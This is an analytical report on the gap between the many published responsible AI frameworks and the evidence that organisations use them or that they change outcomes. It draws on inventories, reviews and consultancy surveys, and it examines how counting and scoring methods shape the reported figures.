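# Why responsible AI frameworks multiply faster than they are adopted or tested

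## What counts as a responsible AI framework, and as adopting or testing one?

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work of making artificial intelligence systems fair, safe, transparent, private and accountable, and the research field that studies this work. Since about 2016, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners have published hundreds of schemes to guide it, ranging from one-page lists of values to software packages. Here, "framework" means any of these schemes. Far fewer have a documented place in the daily work of the people who build AI, and fewer still come with evidence that they change what those people build. "Adopted" and "tested" can each mean several different things, so explaining this imbalance requires using both words carefully.

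### From principles to tools, risk lists and standards

The first wave of frameworks consisted mostly of principles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, began its work on AI in 2016 and convened a group of more than 50 experts in 2018. In May 2019 its members adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a month later the G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. By 2019 more than 20 firms, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, had their own AI principles or policies, according to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020). *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2019 analysis by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance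 of harm, responsibility, and privacy.

Agreement at that level gave engineers little to act on, and critics such as Brent Mittelstadt argued in the same year that principles alone were not enough. Researchers and companies turned to tools, and then to lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, all but five of them from after 2020. An international management standard came out in December 2023. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes a shift among AI developers towards "responsible AI" or "AI safety" programmes built on risk management, evaluation benchmarks and incident reporting. These newer kinds of framework added to the older principles without replacing them, and the OECD revised its own principles in 2023 and again in 2024.

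### One value in six kinds of framework

Fairness appears in nearly all of them, and it means something different to the reader each time.

A **principle set** is a list of values that AI development should respect. The OECD text has five principles, the second of which lists fairness among other values, including dignity, privacy, diversity, social justice and labour rights. The text defines "AI system" but not "fairness", so readers need another source to judge whether a particular system is fair.

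A **risk taxonomy** classifies the harms AI may cause, or their causes, and treats unfairness as one of the risks. Slattery and colleagues separate unequal treatment of people because of race, gender or another sensitive characteristic from systems that work worse for some groups, as a speech recogniser might with an unfamiliar accent. They also classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

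An **RAI tool** is an instrument a person can apply directly, such as a checklist, a documentation template or a software toolkit. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are toolkits that calculate fairness metrics, but someone has to choose which metric to use. Schiff and colleagues describe a thoughtful engineer who takes the word "fairness" from a company policy, picks a plausible metric, applies it and reports the choice openly. That choice can determine whether a disparity appears at all. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, and those are exactly the people who would repay. A metric that compares approval rates (disparate impact) gives 40/60, or 0.67, which is a large disparity. A metric that compares approval rates among people who would repay (equal opportunity) gives 100% for both groups, which is no disparity. Even a well-chosen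 metric leaves out much of what social scientists mean by fairness. For instance, a sentencing algorithm may work poorly when moved from one jurisdiction to another, or a judge may trust it too much.

An **evaluation framework** sets out what to measure in an AI system and how. BBQ, a benchmark that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of questions about passages that describe two people from different social groups. Many of the passages don't contain the answer, so the correct reply is that there isn't enough information to tell. The bias score depends on how often a model's wrong answers follow a stereotype. By this measure, a model is fair if its answers to a fixed set of questions show no such pattern. This makes models easy to compare but reveals little about any one product.

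A **management standard** sets requirements for the organisation and leaves decisions about the model to the organisation. The main example is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 42001. It lists fairness, security, safety and transparency among the concerns for which an organisation should have a process, but deliberately avoids specific guidance on what that process should be. An auditor checks conformity, which the standard defines as "fulfilment of a requirement", and the standard doesn't require any particular fairness score.

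A **law** can require a measurement. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The audit must include an impact ratio for each sex and race or ethnicity category and for their combinations, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, the same calculation as in the bank example. Employers must publish the result. The law does not require them to act on it, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

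So a single employer could endorse the OECD principles, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and publish an impact ratio of 0.67, all without breaching Local Law 144.

### The gap, and the steps inside it

The **principles-to-practice gap** is researchers' term for the difference between the values an organisation endorses and what its developers do. Schiff and colleagues contrast the software company SAP, which proposed a steering committee and an advisory panel to go with its principles, with the consultancy Futurice, which promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing bias" without saying how.

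In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) object that the idea of a gap between principles and practice treats the problem as a lack of awareness, compliance or implementation that somebody could fix. They interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems for detecting human trafficking, and concluded that institutions and professions shape which issues people recognise as ethical problems. If so, a developer may depart from a principle without noticing that it applied. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot settle the matter for the industry, but the objection is a good reason not to assume that developers who depart from a principle have knowingly broken a commitment.

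There are at least six points where a framework can stall, although the word "gap" suggests a single jump. Adoption, meaning use in real work, begins only at the fourth.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Survey or interview answers from the people concerned | Whether they think the framework worth following |
| Endorsement | A signature or a public statement | Whether the organisation's own rules changed |
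| Official policy | An internal rule approved by top management | Whether anyone follows it |
| Use by a team | Completed templates, software logs, observation at work | Whether the results affected anything |
| Changed decision | A record of what the team planned before, what it did after, and why | Whether the system got any better |
| Changed outcome | Measurements of the system or of the people it affects, with a comparison case | Whether the same would happen elsewhere |

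The early steps are easy to document. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the OECD's AI principles. Those endorsements are a diplomatic achievement, but they are not evidence of what development teams in those jurisdictions do.

Most of what researchers know about the later steps comes from people in industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of these practitioners. It distinguishes awareness from knowledge (having the skills to do the work) and from attitudes (how much people value responsible AI against, say, speed to market). A developer can easily be aware of responsible AI without having the skills to practice it or placing much value on it.

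Their review also includes examples of failure at almost every step in the chain. Some organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expert staff to carry it out, so the policy was little used. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked from the results to justify the model they already had. A software log would have recorded this as heavy use. In a 2022 study, some participants did change a decision, deleting the applicant's sex from the data to try to remove bias. But other columns often carry much the same information, so a model can still treat men and women differently.

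Laws can also be poorly enforced. New York's State Comptroller found enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing poorly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The steps don't always happen in order. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues read, RAI work often began with individual advocates who had no policy behind them, so an organization without a policy may still be using a framework. Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to a framework, so the last row of the table requires a comparison.

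That last kind of evidence is scarce. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, three used contextual inquiry to observe practitioners at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn what people know and what they say they use, but a poor way to find out whether a system became fairer.

### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

"Testing", like "adoption", can mean several things. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) distinguishes three qualities that a test might measure. **Usability** is how easily the intended users can apply a tool. **Efficacy** is whether the tool produces the desired outcome under ideal, controlled conditions. **Effectiveness** is whether using it in a real setting causes the desired change, either in how people develop AI or in the resulting system.

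A company might introduce a two-page documentation template. For each new model, engineers record where the training data came from, which groups the data under-represents and which uses to avoid. The template is meant to stop unsuitable models from launching.

A researcher tests usability by timing fifteen engineers as they fill in the template. Nearly all finish within half an hour and call the template clear. The researcher then tests efficacy by staging a mock launch review of a model with badly skewed data and giving the completed template to a random half of the reviewers. Those who have it recommend a delay far more often, so the template can work.

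Then the company starts using the template. Engineers fill it in on the afternoon before each launch, the launch committee never opens the file, and every product ships on the same date and in the same form as it would have without the template. The template is still usable and its efficacy result still holds, but its effectiveness is zero. The researcher could not have learned this from the first two studies. That would require comparing launch decisions in teams that have the template with those in similar teams that don't, or at least comparing decisions before and after the template was introduced.

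The example is invented, but Berman and colleagues describe the mechanism. An engineer may find a documentation protocol easy to use in a study and then fail to win a manager's support for the time it takes. Evaluations tend to miss this because they usually involve one person using the tool alone, whereas AI developers work in teams, where the tool's user may not be the one who makes the decisions.

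High usability can even be a drawback. Some tools are meant to interrupt developers' usual way of working and make them reflect, and a version that fits easily into a busy week may no longer do that. Still, a tool nobody can operate will change nothing, and Berman and colleagues want effectiveness studies in addition to usability studies.

Other writers use these words more loosely. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, count a tool as validated if its creators offer any of several kinds of evidence, from a hypothetical case study to results from real use. That rule is reasonable for a broad survey, and in this report **validation** likewise means any evidence that a tool is usable or effective. The ISO/IEC standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its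 planned results. A company that planned ten impact assessments and completed all ten has done well by that definition, even if no product changed.

### A label without a fixed meaning

"Responsible AI" has no agreed definition. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues examined twelve systematic reviews that dealt with the subject and found that five did not define the term. An earlier study they cite found that only five of 254 papers specifically addressed the definition. Some authors treat the term as a synonym for "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", some treat it as a component of them, and others use it as an umbrella term for fairness, privacy and related concerns.

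The choice of search terms affects every count, because reviewers find only the papers that match them. One of the twelve reviews widened its search from "responsible" to words such as "ethics" and "trust". Reyes-Cruz and colleagues searched for "responsib\*" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and noticed that computational techniques for fairness and explanation were absent from their final set of papers. They suspect their keywords partly explain this, since much of that work never mentions AI by name.

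The rules for what to include matter as much. Berman and colleagues began with 243 candidate tools and excluded 35 as too low-level, mostly mathematical methods, and 17 as too high-level, such as sets of principles. Kuehnert and colleagues use "framework" for documents about the "what" and "why" of responsible AI. They count only tools, which supply the "how", and exclude anything written for governments. Definitions of "tool" also vary. Berman and colleagues include checklists and documentation templates, while Deng and colleagues classify these as "processes" and reserve "tool" for software. Two careful teams could therefore review the same documents and report different totals.

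## How many frameworks are there, and how fast does the number grow?

Nobody has a full count. The largest inventories list about 200 principle sets and related guidelines, a little over 200 responsible AI tools, 74 risk taxonomies and more than 1,300 public policy initiatives. These figures shouldn't be added together, because their compilers used different definitions and the same document can appear in several inventories. Growth is even harder to measure, because an inventory gets longer whether somebody writes a new framework or finds an old one.

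### Principle sets

Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the first comparisons, recalled in a question-and-answer piece for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 there seemed to be "a new set of AI principles every other day". Fjeld could see that some vocabulary kept recurring, but not how similar the documents were. The resulting study compared 36 prominent documents and did not try to find every one that existed.

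Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to find every published set of AI principles. Academic databases don't index most of them, so the team searched the web. They found 27 eligible documents through four pages that collected links, 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", which they followed down to the 200th result, and another 17 through the references in those documents. Organisations kept publishing during the analysis, and by 23 April 2019 the team had added 12 newer documents, for a total of 84. Of these, 88% dated from after 2016.

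Those 84 documents represent fewer than 84 separate initiatives, because the list includes three successive reports from the AI Now Institute, two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* by the engineering association IEEE, and two documents each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The team accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and the list has no documents from Chinese issuers. A later count includes eleven from China.

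AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, kept a running list of AI ethics guidelines. Its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) gives a total of 173, although the inventory's front page still gives 167. The inventory excludes legislation and sorts its entries by whether the issuer can enforce them. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) describes a revised version with more than 160 entries, only a fraction of which had any enforcement mechanism. AlgorithmWatch never had dedicated funding for the inventory, tried unsuccessfully to crowdsource its upkeep, and stopped taking submissions in April 2024.

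The count that includes the Chinese documents is also the largest. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, started with AlgorithmWatch's 167 entries and 90 from a second repository, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. They removed duplicates, searched the web for documents that both repositories had missed, and ended with 200 documents from 37 countries. The two repositories had 257 entries in total, so at least 57 must have been dropped, most of them presumably duplicates. The four counts, of 36, 84, 173 and 200 documents, therefore largely cover the same ones.

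Governments and private companies each produced 24% of the 200 documents, civil society groups 17%, other non-profit organisations 16% and academic institutions 12.5%. Jobin and colleagues had found nearly the same balance between companies (22.6%) and government agencies (21.4%). The mix varies by place. In North America companies were the largest group, with about 35% of documents, while in China academic institutions wrote five of the eleven.

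South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5% of the guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues warn against concluding that people there ignore AI ethics, and point to African research papers and data protection laws that a search for published guidelines would miss.

### Did the output of principle sets peak?

Corrêa and colleagues' data include 61 documents from 2018, the busiest year, 68 from 2017 and 2019 combined, and 71 from all other years. Taken at face value, these counts suggest a boom that began in 2017 and ended after 2019.

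The rise is believable because Jobin and colleagues observed it independently, and Corrêa and colleagues identify events that may have triggered it. In 2016 journalists reported racial disparities in COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica turned out to have used personal data without consent.

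The fall after 2018 is less certain. AlgorithmWatch last updated its inventory in April 2020, so a principle set from 2021 could probably enter the larger count only through the supplementary web search or the smaller repository. Any list compiled mostly in 2019 and 2020 will seem to show that publication nearly stopped soon afterwards. AlgorithmWatch also describes the number of guidelines as increasing in 2019 and 2020, which doesn't fit a sharp peak in 2018.

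Still, we might expect some slowing, because a company or ministry needs only one set of principles, and many of the large ones had theirs by 2019. Attention was also moving to legislation. Corrêa and colleagues cite figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index report showing that the number of AI-related bills passed into law rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. But even if fewer organizations were publishing their first principles, they could still publish revisions, sector-specific versions and principles for generative AI. To find out whether growth has slowed, somebody would have to run a single search, with the same rules, across all the years up to the present.

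### Tools and public policies

Counts of tools came slightly later. *From what to how*, by Morley and colleagues, was an early review of AI ethics tools and methods, published in 2020. In more recent reviews, Berman and colleagues started from 243 candidates, and Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 226 tools. Each review covers the field at one point in time and under its own rules, so subtracting an earlier total from a later one would not give a growth rate.

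The largest collection of public policy initiatives is on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* reports over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. This is by far the longest of the inventories, but it is the least comparable with the others because it covers public AI policy in general, and many entries may have little to do with fairness or safety.

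The recorded count also depends on reporting. National contact points supply information about their own countries, and visitors to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) can report missing policies. The current version replaced an older database and greatly expanded its coverage, so some of the increase comes from better record-keeping.

### Risk taxonomies

The best-documented growth is in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risk taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues maintain. They publish numbered versions and list what they add, as in *Repository Update* (2025).

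| Version | Source documents | Risk categories extracted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 |
| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 |
| April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The number of documents rose by 72% in 16 months, from 43 to 74, which is about 50% a year ((74/43)^(12/16) ≈ 1.50). The same calculation for risk categories gives a little over 80% a year.

Neither figure is a rate of publication, because many of the added documents were old. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists thirteen documents added in December 2024, six of them published before that year, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Five of the nine documents added in December 2025 dated from 2023 or 2024. Across those two batches, half of the apparent growth came from documents from an earlier calendar year.

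The team's search method also changed. For the first version, Slattery and colleagues searched academic and preprint databases in April 2024, followed citations forwards and backwards, and consulted experts, which produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learns from the reviewers' choices and indicates when further reading is unlikely to find anything relevant. Of the 43 documents they accepted, fewer than half (21) came from the databases, while 13 came from citations and nine from experts.

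All additions since then have come from recommendations. Between May 2024 and March 2025 the team received 44 and accepted 22. Over the next nine months it received 78 and accepted nine, so the acceptance rate fell from 50% to 12%. People may have been running out of eligible taxonomies to suggest, or the project may have become better known and attracted more unsuitable suggestions. Either way, the number added in each period depends heavily on who happens to write in.

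The inclusion rules also lower the count, because the team leaves out taxonomies that cover only one sector, such as medicine, or only one category of risk, and any that aren't in English. Of the 74 documents, 69 were published after 2020, or about 14 a year through 2025. That rate is a minimum for broad, English-language taxonomies, because the team has had less time to find recent ones. The flow is steady, but the publication dates don't show output growing by half every year.

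The risk total is even weaker evidence, because it depends on how finely each source divides the subject. The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 new categories, while the nine added in December 2025 contributed about 200. One taxonomy from the December 2024 batch, by Zeng and colleagues, has more than 300 categories, roughly as many as the repository recorded for all thirteen documents in that batch. The 1,725 entries also represent a smaller number of different risks. Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,506 of them into 24 subdomains, an average of about 63 entries each.

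### The research literature

How large is the academic literature on responsible AI? Depending on the search, the answer is 380 articles, 1,775 or 17,799.

The largest figure comes from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, a bibliometric study, meaning one that analyses publication records in bulk. They searched two databases, Scopus and the Web of Science, for articles dated between January 2015 and October 2023 and filed under artificial intelligence. An article qualified if its title or keywords contained any of fourteen terms, among them "fair\*", "bias", "discriminat\*", "reliab\*" and "security". (The asterisk stands for any ending.)

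These search terms are very broad. "Bias" is also an ordinary statistical term for systematic error, and "discriminat\*" matches "discriminative", which describes a common type of machine learning model unrelated to prejudice. Most of the articles that could be linked to a responsibility topic concerned privacy or security, and only a few concerned explainability, transparency or trustworthiness. The conferences that published the most of these articles include several on communications networks and computer vision. Much of this is probably good work on encryption and network security by people who wouldn't describe it as responsible AI.

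Zhang and colleagues ran a second search for articles that use the phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible artificial intelligence", and found only 380 in the Web of Science, even with abstracts included. Which countries appear to lead the field also depends on the search. China and the United States account for more than 40% of publications in the broad collection, but no Chinese institution is among the most productive in the narrow one.

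The middle figure comes from counting papers by venue instead of by keyword. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses all 1,775 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from their founding in 2018 to July 2025. It also uses 1,780 papers from the neighbouring field of AI safety, collected partly from research laboratories' websites. Including these would double the total, but whether they belong to responsible AI depends on the definition.

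All of these collections have grown, but so has AI research in general. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the AI Index, counts 992 responsible AI (RAI) papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 28.8%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that papers of all kinds at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, an average of about 26% a year. The two studies don't cover the same conferences or period, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the growth in RAI papers may reflect the growth of AI research.

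The number of empirical studies of industry practice has grown at a similar rate from a much smaller base. Deng and colleagues found two from 2019, 37 from 2023 and 49 from 2024. By August 2025 they had found 21 from that year. The pace may have eased, or papers may just take time to reach the databases. In 2024 there were about 26 RAI papers at the leading conferences for each study Deng and colleagues found. These counts again come from different sources, but no plausible correction would bring them close together.

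A publication count can show where researchers put their effort and roughly when, but somebody has to read the papers to separate those that propose a framework from those that criticise or test one. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, for instance, bases its bibliometric results mainly on titles and abstracts.

Citation counts are similarly weak evidence of use. Corrêa and colleagues cite Jobin and colleagues partly to complain that their sample was too small, and a database counts that the same as a citation from someone who built on the work. A framework could have thousands of citations and no users outside universities. Use can also go uncited, because an engineer who works through a fairness checklist before every launch has no reason to write a paper about it, so a framework in daily use at a hundred companies could have few citations.

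### How different are the frameworks from one another?

If most new frameworks repeated older ones, the totals would overstate how much guidance exists. Sets of principles do seem repetitive at first. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 73 mention transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 avoidance of harm, 60 responsibility, and 47 privacy. No principle appears in all 84, but someone who had read a handful of the documents could guess most of what the next would contain.

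Part of this agreement comes from how researchers group terms. The heading "justice and fairness" also covers equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and the ability to challenge a decision. A text that recommends that engineers remove bias from training data therefore counts as agreeing with one that recommends a right of appeal, though the two would lead to very different work.

The percentages depend on how a study selects documents and groups ideas. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' study but in 97% of the 36 that Fjeld and colleagues examined. Fjeld's group chose prominent documents and gathered related ideas under broad themes, both of which would tend to raise the figure.

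The frameworks use the same terms but disagree about what they require. On fairness, Corrêa and colleagues contrast an Internet Society paper, which connects it with economic opportunities for everyone, with New Zealand's principles, which say AI systems should not cause unjust harm. A system could easily avoid causing unjust harm and do nothing for economic opportunity. On accountability, most documents hold developers responsible, but some extend responsibility to users and a few even to the algorithm. IBM's guide for designers says AI should follow the values of "your user group", while another document in the collection refers to benefiting "the people", who may include many non-users.

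Some of the disagreement depends on who published the framework. Government documents mention transparency most often (89.5% of them), while company documents most often mention reliability (87.5%) and civil society documents fairness (88.2%). Jobin and colleagues found that calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, whereas mostly companies suggested technical solutions to make AI more transparent. They also found conflicts between principles. Reducing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, while privacy gives people more control over whether their data is included. The documents seldom explain which principle should take priority.

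Risk taxonomies tend to cover the same subjects, even though each typically leaves many out. The average taxonomy in the MIT repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three quarters of the documents discuss failures and limitations of AI systems, and a similar share discuss social, economic or environmental harm. Only 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and just two documents consider the welfare of AI systems themselves.

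Taxonomies can also use the same label for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one taxonomy refers to a model leaking personal details from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. A company that used the first taxonomy as its checklist would have no item on surveillance, even though both taxonomies list privacy.

The number of distinct ideas is much smaller than the number of documents, but larger than the short list of common principles suggests. Some of the repetition has a purpose. In Jobin and colleagues' collection, 24 of the 84 documents address the issuer's own members or employees. A tenth company that publishes principles resembling those of the previous nine adds little to ethics, but it commits itself publicly, which the other companies could not do for it.

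Practical guidance is much rarer. Only three of the 84 documents are written specifically for developers or designers, although many are meant for several audiences. Corrêa and colleagues classed about 2% of the 200 documents in the later count as offering practical means of implementation.

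## How many organisations say they use them?

In three recent surveys, 85% to 89% of large organisations said they had some kind of responsible AI policy or programme. The share with a mature programme ranges from less than 1% to 25%, depending on the definition of "mature". Nearly all these figures come from senior people answering questionnaires about their own employers, so they are better evidence of official policy than of what developers do.

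### What the main surveys found

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 11% of businesses have no responsible AI policy, down from 24% a year earlier. The figure comes from a survey Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey. About 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, and the respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. The previous round had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*.

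The 24% and 11% are the shares of respondents who chose "Have not implemented RAI policies" when asked about the impact of responsible AI policies. The other nine options included effects such as greater customer trust or a slower launch. The other 89% only had to choose one of these, and 20% chose "no significant impact". The 13-point fall is too large to be sampling error, but a change in the kind of company that answered could explain part of it.

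BCG, another consultancy, runs a similar series with MIT Sloan Management Review. In its latest survey, from 2025, 85% of 1,221 respondents in 70 countries were implementing responsible AI, compared with 52% in 2022. Only 25% had what BCG calls a fully mature framework, up from 16%. Organisations may not have to do much to count as "implementing" responsible AI, which BCG (2022) defined as a framework of principles, policies, tools and processes that serves the good of society "while still achieving transformative business impact".

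A third consultancy, Accenture, helped pay for the most detailed study. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 companies in February and March 2024 and gave each one two scores. The organisational score covers governance, such as risk processes and training. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as testing a model's performance across demographic groups. On the organisational score, 72% of companies reached the top two of five levels, but 7% did on the operational score, and only 0.8% reached its top level.

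The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a guide for executives and governments written with Accenture, states that less than 1% of organisations have "fully operationalized" responsible AI. The Forum credits the underlying survey of 1,500 companies to Accenture and Stanford. Reuel and colleagues appear to have analysed an earlier round of that survey, which covered 1,000 companies in 2024. If so, the Forum's "less than 1%" and their 0.8% are not independent findings.

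| Survey | Respondents | Have at least a policy, strategy or programme | Count as mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organisations, 2025–26 | 89% | Average of 2.3 on a four-level scale |
| BCG | 1,221 people, 2025 | 85% | 25% |
| World Economic Forum | 1,500 companies, 2025 | 86% | Less than 1% |

The Forum's data on a single group of companies can support both headlines. At stage 1, a company's efforts are ad hoc. At stage 2 it has defined a strategy but barely put it into practice, and at stage 3 it has systematically implemented a variety of measures. At stage 4 it also anticipates risks across its suppliers and partners and involves outside stakeholders. In 2025, 14% of companies were at stage 1, 67% at stage 2 and 19% at stage 3. So 86% had at least a strategy, but almost none had reached stage 4. The "more than 99%" who fall short of stage 4 include the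 19% at stage 3, who may still be doing a good deal.

Accenture's *Make responsible AI pervasive and systematic in the enterprise* reports that 2% of companies say they have fully implemented responsible AI. BCG's figure of 25% is more than ten times as high. Differences between the samples may contribute, but a gap that large suggests that "fully" means different things in the two surveys.

### How a maturity score works

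A maturity model sorts organisations into levels by how developed their practices are. Reuel and colleagues published their questions and scoring rules, so we can score an imaginary insurance company.

The organisational score covers eight areas, including risk identification, monitoring, executive sponsorship and training. Each has five possible answers, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. For training, a company with no official programme gets 0, one that gives high-level training to the staff responsible gets 50, and one with continuing training for each role gets 100. Suppose the insurer's executive picks the 75-point answer in six areas and the 50-point answer in two. The average is (6 × 75 + 2 × 50) / 8 = 68.75, which falls within the 62.5 to 87.5 range for "Managed", the second-highest level.

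For the operational score, the executive chooses the relevant risks from a list of 13, then answers questions only about safeguards against those risks. The insurer chooses fairness, with five safeguards, and reliability, with six. A safeguard earns 100 points if it is "fully operationalized" and 0 otherwise. The last column below shows what the same answers would earn on a graded scale like the one for the organisational score.

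| Answer | Number of safeguards | Points each, actual rule | Points each, graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully operationalised | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Rolling out | 4 | 0 | 75 |
| Ad hoc | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| Not applied | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | **27** | **68** |

Under the actual rule, the insurer is at "Assessing", the second-lowest level. On the graded scale it would be at "Managed", the same level as its organisational score, so in this example the whole gap between the company's governance and its safeguards comes from the scoring.

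The example is invented, and the gap in the actual scores may be mostly genuine, but the published rules treat the two halves differently. A company that is still rolling out a risk management framework can earn 75 points for it, while one still rolling out a bias test earns none. The strict rule is defensible, because a bias test that covers only some of a company's models does nothing for people affected by the others. But Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference between their two scores as a gap between planning and execution, and part of it may come from the scoring rules.

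The rule can also penalise companies for being open about their risks. If the insurer adds environmental damage to its list, it is scored on five more safeguards. If none of these is fully in place, its score drops from 27 to 19, even though its products haven't changed. Reuel and colleagues found that companies that named more risks tended to have slightly lower operational scores. They suggest that having more risks makes mitigation harder, but the scoring rule could also produce this pattern.

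Few companies may reach the top level even if individual safeguards are fairly common. The threshold is 87.5 points, so a company with 11 relevant safeguards needs at least ten fully in place. If each safeguard were in place at 70% of companies, independently of the others, only about 11% of companies would have ten or more. That share would be higher if, as is likely, companies with one safeguard tend to have others.

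Even the strict score doesn't measure use, because the full wording of the "fully operationalized" answer begins "We require this measure to be implemented". An executive could truthfully choose it at a company that has the rule but no staff to carry it out, a situation Deng and colleagues found in some industries.

### Who answers and who pays

Senior executives are well placed to answer questions about budgets and policies, but they are less likely to know whether a team tested last month's model for bias. They also have reasons to present their company well. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by keeping responses anonymous and reversing the direction of some questions. They warn that companies willing to answer may differ from those that aren't.

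Their screening probably raised the results as well. They excluded companies with annual revenue below $500 million, companies that didn't use AI, and respondents with no view of how their company made decisions about responsible AI. A small firm that buys a hiring tool and has never discussed its risks would not appear in the data.

The obstacles reported in a survey also depend on who answers it. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, 48% named resources or budget, and 41% named regulatory uncertainty. Only 14% named a lack of executive support. That figure may be accurate, but the respondents were business leaders, who are less likely than others to report their own lack of support as an obstacle.

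The reported knowledge gap also depends on the question. When Reuel and colleagues asked whether companies had enough talent for particular kinds of responsible AI work, about 80% said yes for governance, legal compliance, technical risk mitigation and cybersecurity. Both findings can be true if companies have enough specialists but their other staff lack training, though each survey alone would give a very different idea of what companies need.

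McKinsey, BCG and Accenture all sell advice on AI, and some of their survey reports double as marketing. After finding that companies neglect testing, BCG recommends two of its own testing tools. In an infographic, Accenture says companies that offer products with responsible AI can expect a 25% increase in customer loyalty and satisfaction. McKinsey reports that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI have more mature programmes and get more value from AI, and calls such spending "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But large, profitable companies can afford both good governance and good AI, so the correlation doesn't show that the spending pays off.

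Firms that sell help with responsible AI stand to benefit when a survey finds that nearly every company has started and almost none has finished. There is no sign that any of the three firms altered the answers, but they did decide what a company must do to count as mature. Executives' optimism raises the figures and a demanding top level lowers them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

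Some figures also change as people repeat them. The survey behind one AI Index figure found that the share of organisations giving "AI-specific governance roles" the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. The survey did not count the roles, but the AI Index's summary says they grew 17% in 2025. *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, repeats the claim as evidence that the profession is maturing.

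### Influence is not use

The Stanford and McKinsey survey also asked which regulations and frameworks influenced organisations' decisions about responsible AI. The most common answer was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, at 60%. The EU's AI Act followed at 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 at 36%, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST at 33%. Only 12% reported no influence.

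The 36% is the share of organisations that named ISO/IEC 42001, not the share that apply it. A company could name the standard because it holds a certificate, because a customer asked about it, or because it used a few of the standard's headings in an internal policy. The ISO and NIST options were also new in this round, so there are no earlier figures to show whether either framework is becoming more common.

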